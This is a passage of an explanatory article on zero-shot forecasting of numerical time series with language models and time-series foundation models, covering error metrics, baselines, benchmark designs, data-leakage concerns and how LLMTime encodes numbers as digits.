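# Zero-shot forecasting of numerical time series with language models: how it transfers and whether it shows general capability

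## What does it mean to forecast a series zero-shot?

A time series is a sequence of numbers recorded in time order, such as the electricity a town uses each hour. Forecasting a series means estimating its future values from its past ones. Statisticians have traditionally chosen a model and estimated its parameters separately for each dataset. In zero-shot forecasting, an already trained model receives the past values of a new series and forecasts the next ones without any change to its parameters. Some of these models learned from large collections of other time series. Others are language models, which were trained to continue text rather than to forecast.

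A good zero-shot score may show that the model has some general grasp of how sequences behave, depending on how the score works and what else could have produced it.

### Series, forecasts and language models

A model's context is the past values it receives, and its horizon is the future steps it has to predict. Most practical series contain regularities that make prediction possible. A trend is a sustained rise or fall. Seasonality is a pattern that repeats after a fixed number of steps, *m*, such as 24 for hourly data with a daily cycle or 7 for daily data with a weekly one. One series can have several seasonal patterns, as when a shop sells most on Fridays and Saturdays and also sells more in summer. Statisticians call a series nonstationary if its behaviour changes over time, for example because its average level keeps rising. The past of such a series is a poorer guide to its future.

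A point forecast gives one number for each future step. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution over possible values, usually as a set of quantiles or as many sampled futures. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write the task as estimating

$$\hat{p}(y_{T+1:T+H} \mid I_T)$$

where *T* is the last observed step, *H* the length of the horizon and *I* the information available at *T*. On this reading a point forecast is a summary of the distribution, for instance its median.

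Language models do something formally similar, called next-token prediction. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of the tokens that come next in the training text. To generate text, the model draws a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

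In-context learning is the ability to pick up a pattern from the input alone, without any change to the model's parameters. For example, a capable model can translate an English word into French after seeing a few English words paired with their French translations. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, treat forecasting as another case of this. Chen and Wang (2026), however, argue in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that a forecast's dependence on the history does not establish which mechanism produced it. They also argue that the theory of in-context learning makes assumptions about how the examples in a prompt relate to one another. A forecasting context is a single path in which each value depends on earlier ones, so the theory does not apply to forecasting without further argument.

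### Scoring a forecast

The simplest scores average the misses over the horizon. Mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE) are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h}| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} (y_{T+h} - \hat{y}_{T+h})^2$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the forecast and $y$ the outcome. Under MSE a miss twice as large counts four times as much. Both depend on the units of the series, which makes them awkward for zero-shot work, where one model forecasts megawatts, page views and exchange rates, and somebody wants a single figure for all of them.

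Percentage errors look like the obvious remedy. But Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed that they become infinite or undefined on quite ordinary data, such as the sales of a product that sells nothing in some months. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead, which divides the MAE by the average error that a naive forecast makes within the context:

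$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T} |y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

For a series without seasonality, *m* is 1. Suppose the context is 10, 12, 11 and 13, the forecast is 13 and 13, and the outcome is 14 and 12. The forecast misses by 1 both times, so the MAE is 1. Successive values in the context differ by 2, 1 and 2, so the average naive error is 5/3. The MASE is 1 divided by 5/3, or 0.6.

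A forecast can have a MASE below 1 without being better than the naive forecast, although people often assume otherwise. In the example, the forecast 13, 13 repeats the last observed value, so it is the naive forecast, and it scores 0.6 because the two test values happened to be easier to predict than the context. The naive forecast can also score above 1, especially over long horizons, because the denominator measures errors only one step (or one season) ahead. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) evaluates thirteen forecasters on seven groups of series. The MASE of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, ranged from 0.82 on monthly Wikipedia page views to about 2.4 on daily exchange rates. So a model's MASE means little unless it is compared with the baseline's MASE on the same series.

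The denominator can also be almost zero. One series in the same study recorded hydroelectric generation in a part of Denmark that has essentially no hydropower, so it was zero except for one tiny reading. Two neural networks predicted a small positive amount and scored a MASE of 400 million and 60 million, enough to raise the average for a group of 47 series by six orders of magnitude. The ranking of the methods in that group stayed the same, which is a good reason to look at ranks as well as means.

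Probabilistic forecasts need a score for the whole distribution. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 dx = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|$$

*F* is the cumulative distribution that the model forecasts, and *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from it. The integral compares *F* with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. The expression on the right is easier to calculate by hand. It is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome, minus half the forecast's spread, which is the average distance between two draws. If the outcome is 14, a forecast of exactly 13 has no spread and scores 1, its absolute error. A forecast that gives equal chances to 12 and 14 scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and one that gives equal chances to 6 and 20 scores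 7 − 3.5 = 3.5. Lower scores are better, so expressing uncertainty helps only if the amount is about right. CRPS is a "proper" scoring rule, which means forecasters have an incentive to state their true belief (*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, 2017). Many benchmarks approximate it with the weighted quantile loss, which uses a handful of quantiles instead of the full distribution.

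### The forecasts to beat

The naive forecast repeats the last value. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, for example using last Wednesday's value for next Wednesday. Each is the right forecast for some series. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* notes that the seasonal naive forecast is optimal when each value equals the one a season earlier plus random noise. Daily exchange rates approximately follow the non-seasonal version, where each value equals the previous one plus noise, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not distinguish any of their thirteen methods from seasonal naive on these rates.

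The Theta method first removes the seasonal pattern from a series, then makes two versions of what is left: a straight trend line and a copy with its bends doubled. It extends the trend line straight ahead and extends the copy by exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which older values count for less. It then averages the two forecasts and restores the seasonal pattern. Theta won the M3 forecasting competition in 2000 and remains hard to beat on seasonal data.

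ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. "Integrated" refers to differencing: the method models the changes in a series, $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, which removes a steady trend. With one term of each kind the model is

$$\Delta y_t = c + \phi\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$$

The autoregressive coefficient φ carries over part of the previous change, and the moving-average coefficient θ carries over part of the previous surprise, ε. Automatic versions, usually called AutoARIMA, search for the best number of terms for each series.

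Theta and ARIMA estimate their parameters only from the context of the series they forecast. A zero-shot model gets the same context but has also been trained on other data. Comparing them therefore tests whether that training produces more accurate forecasts than fitting a simple model to the context.

### Three kinds of system, one label

Researchers apply the term "zero-shot" to systems that differ a good deal.

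A *prompted language model* is an unchanged text model. In LLMTime, Gruver and colleagues' method, it receives the series as a string of digits and writes more digits. Nobody has trained it to forecast, though its training text may well have contained tables of numbers.

An *adapted language model* is a forecaster with a pretrained language model inside it. An input layer typically cuts the series into patches, which are short runs of consecutive values, and turns each patch into a vector of the size the language model expects. An output layer turns the language model's output vectors back into numbers. Tan, Merrill and colleagues examined three such designs in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024). One of them, OneFitsAll, freezes the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) and trains the positional embeddings, the normalisation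 layers and the linear layers at either end. Another, Time-LLM, freezes the whole language model and trains a layer that matches patches to word vectors. The outer layers have to learn from some series, so an adapted model forecasts zero-shot only if the dataset it trained on (the source dataset) differs from the one it is tested on (the target dataset). Tan and colleagues mostly trained and tested these models on different parts of the same dataset.

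A *time-series foundation model* has usually never processed text. Chronos and TimesFM, for example, learned from large collections of time series and then forecast new ones from their context. The terminology is confusing because Chronos uses the architecture of a language model.

All of these can satisfy the usual definition. For Chen and Wang, zero-shot forecasting is prediction without parameter estimation on the target, and whether the pretraining data excluded the target is a separate matter. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting*, build their whole argument on that gap. "No parameter updates" describes what happens to the model. It leaves open what information the system may draw on, either stored in its parameters beforehand or supplied when it makes the forecast. They sort systems by the main source of that information:

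- **A frozen language-model prior.** An unchanged text model continues the numbers, as in LLMTime.
- **Time-series pretraining.** Forecasting knowledge sits in parameters that learned from real or synthetic series, as in Chronos and TimesFM.
- **Retrieved memory.** The system looks up similar series in an external store while forecasting. TimeRAF does this around a time-series foundation model.

These categories cut across the three kinds of system. ChatTime starts from a language model, adds numerical tokens to its vocabulary and continues its training on both series and text. Kong and colleagues classify it under time-series pretraining because it gained its forecasting ability from that training. This classification seems right, but it leaves open how much the original language model contributes, which is the interesting question for ChatTime and for adapted models generally. Retrieval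 raises a different problem, because a system that can fetch stretches of similar series, together with what happened next in each, has an easier task than one that has only the context, even when both appear on the same leaderboard as zero-shot.

Kong and colleagues also want every score reported with how the system encodes the numbers, what kind of forecast the metric evaluates, what information is available at prediction time, and how much computation the forecast takes. Each of these can change a ranking even when what the model has learned stays the same. For instance, if one team scores the median of its sampled forecasts and another scores the full distribution, their results support different claims. Kong and colleagues propose separate leaderboard tracks for systems that use only the target's history, systems that retrieve from a declared store, and systems with access to richer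 context.

### Five explanations of a good score

There are at least five reasons a model might beat the baselines on a dataset it was never fitted to, and more than one can apply at once.

*Transferable structure* is the explanation most people have in mind. Series from unrelated sources share shapes, such as cycles, trends and gradual recoveries after a shock, and a model that learned these shapes from some series can use them to forecast others. Gruver and colleagues extend this explanation to models trained on text. They argue that language models are biased toward simple, repetitive continuations, and that this bias suits many time series because they are simple and repetitive in the same way.

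*Overlap* between training and test data takes two forms, which *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) calls direct and indirect leakage. Overlap is direct if the test series itself was in the training data, perhaps under another name, and indirect if the training data held closely related series from the same dates. In the paper's example, a model trained on Germany's DAX index through the stock market crash of early 2020 can reproduce the crash's shape for the American S&P 500, which was never in its training data, because the same shock caused both indexes to fall.

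*Domain familiarity* does not require the training and test data to overlap in time. A model trained on years of Wikipedia page views has learned how they tend to behave, and next year's will probably behave the same way. Chen and Wang do not count pretraining on related series, or on the target's own earlier history, as leakage in itself. For someone who needs to forecast web traffic, this familiarity is an advantage. It becomes a problem when someone cites the model's score on web traffic as evidence that it can forecast anything.

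*Context copying* requires no knowledge of the series. In the procedure described in *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025), the forecaster finds the earlier stretch of the context that most resembles the last few values and repeats what followed it. After 3, 7, 5, 3, 7, the copied forecast is 5. Zhang and Gilpin relate this to induction heads, small circuits that form during training in transformers (the architecture behind most language models) and complete a repeated sequence by copying what came after its first appearance. A program that only copied from the context predicted chaotic systems more accurately than the leading foundation models they tested.

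Finally, *components other than the language model* may account for a forecast's accuracy. In an adapted model, the patching, normalisation and trained outer layers together form a forecaster even without the language model. When Tan and colleagues deleted the language model, or replaced it with a single small untrained layer and trained that layer with the rest, accuracy usually held steady or improved. Prompted models have fewer added components, but someone still has to choose how to rescale the numbers, write the digits and combine the sampled answers.

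The explanations part ways once the test conditions change. The table gives what each one predicts for the model's advantage over the baselines.

| Explanation | Data recorded after training, familiar source | Domain absent from training | Ablation (removing or replacing one part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable structure | Persists | Persists where the same shapes occur | Falls when random weights replace the pretrained ones |
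| Direct or indirect overlap | Disappears | Disappears, unless related series cover the same dates | Falls after retraining without the overlapping series |
| Domain familiarity | Persists | Shrinks or disappears | Falls after retraining without that domain |
| Context copying | Persists where the context contains a close match | Persists on the same condition | A bare copying rule does equally well |
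| Components other than the language model | Persists | Persists as far as those components transfer | Unchanged without the language model |

The columns show that no single test settles much. Testing on newer data, the most popular safeguard, rules out overlap but none of the other explanations. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which tested foundation models on American economic series from 2025 and 2026, acknowledges that its design excludes memorised test values but "not familiarity with the series' past".

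Testing a model on a new domain removes familiarity as an explanation for its accuracy, but the model could still be copying earlier parts of the context. Detecting copying requires series whose past does not recur. Zhang and Gilpin's earlier *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) found that the accuracy of Chronos declined continuously as they made series more nonstationary, as one would expect if the model were copying. This evidence is only suggestive, because a series that keeps changing its behaviour is harder for almost any method to forecast. A better test would compare the model with a copying rule on the same altered series.

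In some ablations, researchers remove the language model and then train the remaining parts. If the score doesn't change, those parts can forecast equally well alone, though the language model may still have contributed to the original system's forecasts. Either way, text pretraining has not improved accuracy if a forecaster without the language model does as well.

### What "general capability" would have to mean

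Meyer and colleagues point out that language models generalise to entirely different tasks, whereas time-series foundation models generalise to new series, domains and horizons but always perform the same task, continuing a sequence of numbers. "General" can therefore mean that a model forecasts many kinds of series, or that its forecasts show an ability beyond forecasting, and evidence for the first claim does not automatically support the second.

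A testable version of the narrower claim is roughly that one unchanged model, given only the context, is more accurate than seasonal naive, Theta, ARIMA and a copying rule on series from several domains that its training data lacked, all recorded after training ended. The model need not be more accurate on every series. Where the past carries almost no information about the future, as with daily exchange rates, the best available result is a tie with the naive forecast, and a tie there does not count against the model. It is hard to know which domains the training data lacked. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that developers of time-series models disclose at most a summary of their data. For a language model trained on much of the web, the question may have no clear answer.

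The broader claim, that zero-shot forecasting shows general capability, needs more evidence, because a model that forecasts many kinds of series could still be a specialist that has learned many curve shapes. If forecasting skill draws on abilities that a language model also uses for other tasks, then models that are better at those tasks should forecast better too, provided they receive the numbers in an equally usable form. Replacing the text-trained weights with random ones should make the forecasts less accurate. The model should also be able to infer the rule behind a series and apply it where the context contains nothing to copy, for example by continuing a growth pattern into values larger than any it was given. A model that passed the narrower test and failed these would be a useful forecasting tool, but its scores would be very little evidence of general intelligence.

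## How is transfer to an unseen domain measured?

Few published tests of the narrower claim use series that are both from a new domain and recorded after training ended. Most change less, for example only the dataset or the date, and how to interpret their results depends on what changed. The designs below are ordered roughly from lenient to strict, although a test can be strict about dates and lenient about domains.

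### From one dataset to another

The simplest design is to train a forecaster on one dataset and test it on another. This design is common in studies of adapted language models, often with the ETT (Electricity Transformer Temperature) data, which covers two years of oil temperatures and six measures of electrical load from power transformers in China. ETT has four parts (ETTh1, ETTh2, ETTm1 and ETTm2), so there are twelve ways to train on one part and test on another.

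According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Electricity Transformer Temperature*, the four parts come from only two transformers at two stations, each with an hourly version of 17,520 time steps and a 15-minute version of 70,080. OpenML, a repository of machine-learning datasets, describes the "h" files as hourly variants of the "m" files, meant for fast development. *TCCT* (2021), a forecasting paper that uses the data, also lists the same sources for both sets of files. ETTh1 and ETTm1 therefore record the same transformer at two sampling rates, so transfer from ETTh1 to ETTm1 tests a new frequency within the same domain. Transfer from ETTh1 to ETTh2 changes the transformer, but the target is still oil temperature, and the data include the same types of load measurements.

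In *InA-Probe*, Gong, Eldele and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster built around a frozen GPT-2 on all twelve pairs and reported error reductions of up to 37% in "cross-domain scenarios". The 37% comes from h1 to m1, where their MSE was 0.477 and that of the best competitor, a language-model forecaster called TALON, was 0.760. This pair changes only the sampling rate, which makes forecasting harder but has little to do with domains. A daily cycle takes 24 steps in hourly data and 96 in 15-minute data, and the 672 past values that the model receives cover four weeks of hourly data but only one week of 15-minute data. InA-Probe's average MSE is 21% below TALON's over the four pairs that change only the sampling rate, but only 4% below over the four that change only the transformer. Most of the reported gain therefore comes from handling a new sampling rate better. The main comparison also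 leaves out the seasonal naive forecast, so it does not show whether any of these models beat a method that needs no training.

The other standard pair is M3 and M4, two collections of mostly economic, industrial, financial and demographic series from forecasting competitions. Researchers match the subsets by frequency, so a model trained on M4's monthly series forecasts M3's monthly series, and likewise for quarterly and yearly series. For the few subsets with no counterpart, *Closing the Loop* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the M4 quarterly model for M3's "Others" subset, because the forecast horizons match, and the M3 monthly model for M4's weekly, daily and hourly series. Matching by frequency mostly removes the main problem with the ETT pairs, since a yearly cycle takes twelve steps in both sets of monthly data. This makes the test easier, and the two collections also cover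 nearly the same mix of domains.

The usual score for this pair is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|+|\hat{y}_{T+h}|}$$

Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) runs from 0 to 200 and, despite its name, penalizes a low forecast more than a high one that misses by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 110 scores about 9.5 and a forecast of 90 scores about 10.5. If the outcome is zero, any nonzero forecast scores 200.

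F-LLM, the forecaster that Zhang and colleagues propose, had the lowest sMAPE in seven of eight transfers. From M3 to M4, its margins over AutoTimes, an earlier forecaster built on a language model, were tiny: 13.701 against 13.728 on yearly series and 14.535 against 14.558 on monthly series, with no confidence intervals given. From M4 to M3, the margins were larger, for example 15.08 against 15.71 on yearly series. The comparison omits Theta, which won the M3 competition.

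### Leaving datasets out of a large corpus

Time-series foundation models learn from dozens of datasets at once, so their developers hold some datasets back for testing. The Chronos developers, for instance, divided their collection into training data, test data from sources used in training, and data for zero-shot testing. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) provides a training corpus of 88 datasets, with roughly 230 billion values, and a separate set of test data. Teams that train only on this corpus can compare their models without worrying that some were trained on the test series.

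The weakness of holding out a dataset is indirect overlap, because the training data may contain other records of the same events. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured this for daily rainfall in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* The Chronos corpus includes some rain gauges from an American network but not others. Half of the missing gauges they studied are within 39 km of one in the corpus, close enough for the same storm to reach both. They also compared each test window from a missing gauge with records from the five nearest corpus gauges on the same dates. The median correlation with the most similar record was 0.63. A developer could truthfully call these gauges unseen even though the model had trained on much of the same weather. However, the four Chronos models in the study showed no detectable advantage even on the gauges they had trained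 on.

### Public benchmarks

A public benchmark gathers many test datasets and lets any team submit a forecaster. Researchers at Salesforce built one called GIFT-Eval. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) built another, *fev-bench*, mostly at Amazon. It emphasizes covariates, which are additional variables such as prices or planned promotions.

| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 97 tasks from 23 datasets, about 144,000 series | 100 tasks from 96 datasets |
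| Domains | Economics and finance, energy, healthcare, nature, sales, transport, web and cloud operations | Economics, energy, health, nature, retail, mobility, cloud operations |
| Tasks with covariates | None | 46 |
| Aggregation | Geometric mean of errors relative to a baseline; average rank | Skill score over seasonal naive; average win rate |
| Training overlap | The "zero-shot" tag excludes models trained on the benchmark's test data or training data | Developers report overlap, and a substitute score replaces the model's own on those tasks |

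A task is a dataset with a fixed frequency and horizon. GIFT-Eval makes 97 tasks from 23 datasets by reusing the data, with medium and long horizons that are 10 and 15 times the short one. Shchur and colleagues object that such tasks are correlated and add limited information, so fev-bench uses one horizon per dataset. GIFT-Eval's number of series also overstates its breadth, since 99,974 series are economic or financial and only 1,036 come from healthcare. The overall score averages over tasks rather than series, which reduces the effect of this imbalance.

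Both benchmarks avoid adding up raw errors. The fev-bench skill score divides a model's error on each task, $E_r$, by the error of the seasonal naive forecast, $E_r^{\text{naive}}$, and takes a geometric mean over the *R* tasks:

$$S = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log\frac{E_r}{E_r^{\text{naive}}}\right)$$

The skill score uses the geometric mean of a model's error relative to the naive baseline on each task. If a model halves the baseline's error on one task and doubles it on another, the ratios 0.5 and 2 have a geometric mean of 1, so the skill score is 0. Their ordinary average of 1.25 would make the model look 25% worse than the baseline. The win rate is the chance that the model beats a randomly chosen competitor on a randomly chosen task. Shchur and colleagues also resample the tasks a thousand times to check whether a lead would hold with a slightly different selection.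 In their results, Chronos-2 is clearly first, but TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 could easily swap places.

The rules on overlap depend on developers honestly reporting their training data. Since August 2025, GIFT-Eval has reserved its "zero-shot" tag for models that trained on neither the test data nor the training portion of the benchmark. On fev-bench, developers declare which datasets they used, and the organisers replace the model's scores on tasks that use those datasets with the scores of Chronos-Bolt, an older zero-shot model. Developers declared overlap on 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5 and none for Chronos-2. Shchur and colleagues argue that self-reporting is the only practical option because detecting overlap automatically is still an open research problem. The fev-bench rule does not count the same data at another frequency as overlap, so a model that trained on ETTh1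 would pass as zero-shot on ETTm1.

Chronos-2 reached a skill score of 47.3% in the fev-bench paper's probabilistic evaluation, so its typical error was a little over half that of seasonal naive. The best statistical entry, an ensemble, reached 20.7%. Some of this lead comes from Chronos-2's use of covariates. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, it scored 47.0% with them and 40.9% without.

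*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that, by September 2026, TimesFM-3, two variants of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 held the first five places among 29 methods. TabPFN-3.5 itself, a general model for tabular data with no fine-tuning on time series, came sixth. A wrapper turns each series into a table of calendar and seasonal features, from which the model predicts the values by ordinary regression. This result should make people cautious about what a high rank implies, because a strong regression method with well-chosen features can apparently achieve most of the performance the benchmark measures without special training in how series continue.

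### Data that did not exist during training

A temporal hold-out tests a model only on values that postdate its release, so we can know the model did not train on them without having to trust its developers. This works only if the release dates are right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi start all their test forecasts on 1 January 2026 and state that all six pretrained models were public by then, but TimesFM-3 was not. Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026), in *IND-Eval*, date Google's announcement of it to 31 August 2026, just as the longest test period, eight months of Wikipedia page views, was ending. The release dates therefore rule out training on the test values for the other five models but not for TimesFM-3, though it may never have trained on them.

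Recent data are also scarce. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, tested how well Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, a model that Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026, forecast the carbon emissions per unit of electricity in nine Nordic price zones. There were 361 daily forecasts per zone for 2025, but only 14 for the period after Timestral's release. Before running the models, Nicolaysen calculated the smallest difference in mean percentage error that each test could reliably detect: 0.41 points for 2025 and 2.99 points for the later period. On the later data the foundation models were ahead by 0.7 to 1.3 points, which is less than the detectable difference, and Nicolaysen reported the outcome as "not determined". Few evaluations set such a threshold in advance, and many claims based on a few weeks of new data would probably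 not meet one.

Comparing a model's score on old data with its score on new data can give a misleading estimate of the effect of overlap, because the data may also have changed. Yang and colleagues found that Chronos's loss was about 8% lower on rainfall from mid-2024 onward than on rainfall from 2010 to 2014 at the same pool of stations, although only the older data could have been in its training set. The rainfall had changed enough that a simple statistic, calculated without any model, could distinguish the two periods. A fair temporal hold-out therefore compares the model with baselines on the same new series.

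Live benchmarks collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. Impermanent, which Nicolaysen describes, does this for activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, such as the number of changes programmers submit, and scores the forecasts as the data arrive. This mainly guards against evaluators trying several settings once the outcomes are known and keeping the best one. Nicolaysen made the hold-out forecasts after the outcomes existed, so the safeguard there was an analysis plan timestamped before the first model forecast. Shchur and colleagues point out that live benchmarks are too slow for people developing a model, because outcomes can take months to arrive. Impermanent also covers only one kind of source, so a good result there would be weak evidence of performance in other domains.

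*FUTURE-TS empirical*, a 2026 example from a smaller project, bases 25% of its score on public data, 35% on hidden data and 40% on live data. In the run of 4 June 2026, Toto-2.0 came first among 47 models with 0.237, and Chronos-2 came fifth with 0.185. If one part has no score, its weight passes to the others, so the ranking is not based purely on live data. The project's page, *Future-only ranking*, describes it as useful evidence rather than a permanent ranking.

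### New domains and generated series

Testing a model on data from after its training period does not ensure that the kind of data is new to it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that benchmarks need domain hold-outs, which test a model on kinds of data that are absent from its disclosed training corpus. Such hold-outs are hard to construct because training corpora already cover many domains, including most of the seven in GIFT-Eval and the seven in fev-bench.

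Haugland and colleagues come closer to testing transfer to an unseen domain with IND-Eval, a benchmark of 187 tasks from nine public sources. Six of the sources are industrial, covering offshore drilling, oil wells, a laboratory flow experiment, a small power grid, tablet manufacturing and the air compressor of a metro train. The researchers found no documented use of these six in training the models they tested, but could not rule it out because disclosure was incomplete. The other three sources, including ETT, also appear in GIFT-Eval. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error overall and on seven of the nine sources.

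TimesFM-3 had a larger advantage over seasonal naive on the six industrial sources than on the three familiar ones. From the published figures, the geometric mean of its error relative to that baseline is about 0.67 on the industrial sources and 0.80 on the familiar ones. This is encouraging, because the models should do worse on the industrial sources if familiarity explained most of their accuracy, but it is far from conclusive. Many industrial sensors take readings every few seconds or minutes and have no strong seasonal pattern, which makes seasonal naive easy to beat. Theta or ARIMA would be a better baseline. The industrial results also vary widely, from 0.35 on the metro compressor to 0.92 on offshore drilling, where the model barely beat seasonal naive.

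Generated series offer the most control. A researcher who computes a test series from an equation knows that nobody recorded it, knows the rule behind it and can make sure that it never repeats. Zhang and Gilpin, for example, used chaotic systems. Such a test still favours a model trained on output from a similar generator, and a language model's training data may include textbooks that contain the more famous equations.

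The reverse arrangement is to train only on generated series and test on real ones, so the model cannot have seen the test data or any real data from the same domain. Haugland and colleagues trained a small forecaster on output from SarSim0, a simulator based on seasonal ARIMA processes, and tested it on the 54 single-variable GIFT-Eval tasks. Its error was 0.794 times that of seasonal naive, which it beat on 43 tasks. This is fairly direct evidence that general shapes transfer, at least the kind that a seasonal ARIMA process produces. But the choice of shapes matters a great deal. When the researchers added coupled oscillators to the simulator to mimic two kinds of unstable flow in oil wells, the forecaster improved on those wells, but its relative error on GIFT-Eval rose to 1.137, worse than seasonal naive. They trained each version only once and had looked at the oil-well data when designing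 the oscillators, so the gain on the wells is not a clean test of transfer, though these limitations are less likely to explain the loss on GIFT-Eval.

### Scores that hide the models

Even a strict test can fail when thousands of errors are combined into one number, as happened with the Danish hydropower series described earlier. Moghadasi and Ghaderi now drop any series with fewer than three distinct values in its context. The fev-bench score has a more general safeguard, a cap of 100 on the relative error for each task. With 100 tasks, one extreme result can raise a model's overall relative error by only about 5%.

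Ranks are robust because they ignore the size of the difference between models, but this means they can hide large losses. A model that narrowly wins sixty tasks and badly loses forty will have a good win rate. Win rates can also change when a new model joins the comparison, even if the original model's forecasts stay the same.

In the rainfall study, about 73% of the days were dry, so the median of Chronos's sampled forecasts was zero on most days, whatever the model's size. An all-zero forecast has a mean MASE of 0.6398 on these data, and the version of Chronos with 46 million parameters scored the same. If any MASE below 1 counted as a success, a rule that always predicts no rain would succeed. When Yang and colleagues compared the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, with versions of up to 709 million, MASE was identical on 97% to 99% of the windows. The weighted quantile loss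 changed almost as little between models, so they switched to the model's own training loss. They recommend confirming that a metric changes with the model before reporting it, which takes little effort.

Scores can also depend more on the choice of data than on the model. On IND-Eval, the relative MASE of a given model differed by 0.18 on average between two sources, while two models on the same source differed by only 0.05. Replacing a few drilling rigs in the benchmark with compressors would noticeably change the same models' scores.

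The table shows which rival explanations each design can rule out. It has no column for the possibility that components other than the language model explain the result, because only an ablation can test that.

| Design | Overlap with training data | Domain familiarity | Context copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-to-target pairs | Excludes direct overlap with the source dataset, but not with the language model's training text | Not excluded | Not excluded |
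| Many datasets, some left out | Excludes direct overlap if the dataset lists are accurate | Excluded only if developers leave out a whole domain | Not excluded |
| Public benchmark | Excludes direct overlap that developers report | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Temporal hold-out | Excluded if the model's release date is right | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Live benchmark | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
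| Domain hold-out | Mostly excluded if developers disclose their training data | Excluded if developers disclose their training data | Not excluded |
| Newly generated test series | Excluded | Excluded unless training used a similar generator | Excluded if the series never repeats |
| Training on generated series only | Excluded | Excluded unless the designers fitted the simulator to the target | Not excluded |

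## How can a model trained on text continue a series of numbers?

If a prompt is a list of past values separated by commas, a language model's most probable next tokens are usually digits, which serve as a forecast. Gruver and colleagues built LLMTime on this observation, using GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-2 models.

### Writing the series as digits

LLMTime first rescales the series. It subtracts an offset *b* from each value *z* and divides by a scale *a*:

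$$x_t = \frac{z_t - b}{a}, \qquad b = \min_t z_t - \beta\,(\max_t z_t - \min_t z_t)$$

The scale *a* is the α-percentile of the shifted values, and the user chooses α and β. Suppose a shop's monthly sales range from 100 to 1,100 and their 90th percentile is 900. With β = 0 and α = 0.9, *b* is 100 and *a* is 800, so sales of 500 become 0.5 and sales of 1,100 become 1.25. Dividing by a percentile instead of the maximum leaves a few values above 1, so the context includes examples of numbers gaining a digit, and the model can then forecast values larger than any in the context.

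Next, LLMTime gives every number the same count of decimals, which makes the decimal point redundant, and drops the point to save tokens. For GPT-3 it puts spaces between digits and commas between time steps. In Gruver and colleagues' example, with two decimals, the values 0.123, 1.23, 12.3 and 123.0 become

`1 2 , 1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0 , 1 2 3 0 0`

The first number has lost its leading zero and its third decimal, and the third number has gained a zero, so the last two digits of each number are always its decimals.

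The language model then continues the string, typically 20 times, because it draws tokens at random and each run differs. Reversing the encoding gives 20 possible futures. In the sales example, `7 5` means 0.75, which scales back to 0.75 × 800 + 100 = 700. The median of the 20 values at each step is the point forecast, and their quantiles give a probabilistic forecast. LLMTime handles a gap in the data by writing `NaN` ("not a number") in its place.

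The main drawback of using one token per digit is the space it takes up. Only about 300 observations fitted into GPT-3's context window, the maximum amount of text it could process at once. That covers 25 years of monthly data but less than two weeks of hourly data, and each extra decimal place means fewer observations fit.

### Why tokenisation matters

The spaces are there because of how GPT-3 splits text. Its tokeniser uses byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token. This works well for words but produces an arbitrary set of number tokens. For example, 710 may get its own token while 711 does not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Two nearly equal values can therefore become quite different sequences of tokens, which makes it harder for the model to find a pattern in them.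 Developers later adopted more regular schemes for splitting numbers.

| Scheme | Tokens for 42235630 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Byte pair encoding | 422, 35, 630 | GPT-3 |
| Single digits | 4, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 3, 0 | LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, Qwen |
| Groups of three from the left | 422, 356, 30 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Groups of three from the right | 42, 235, 630 | Trinity Large |

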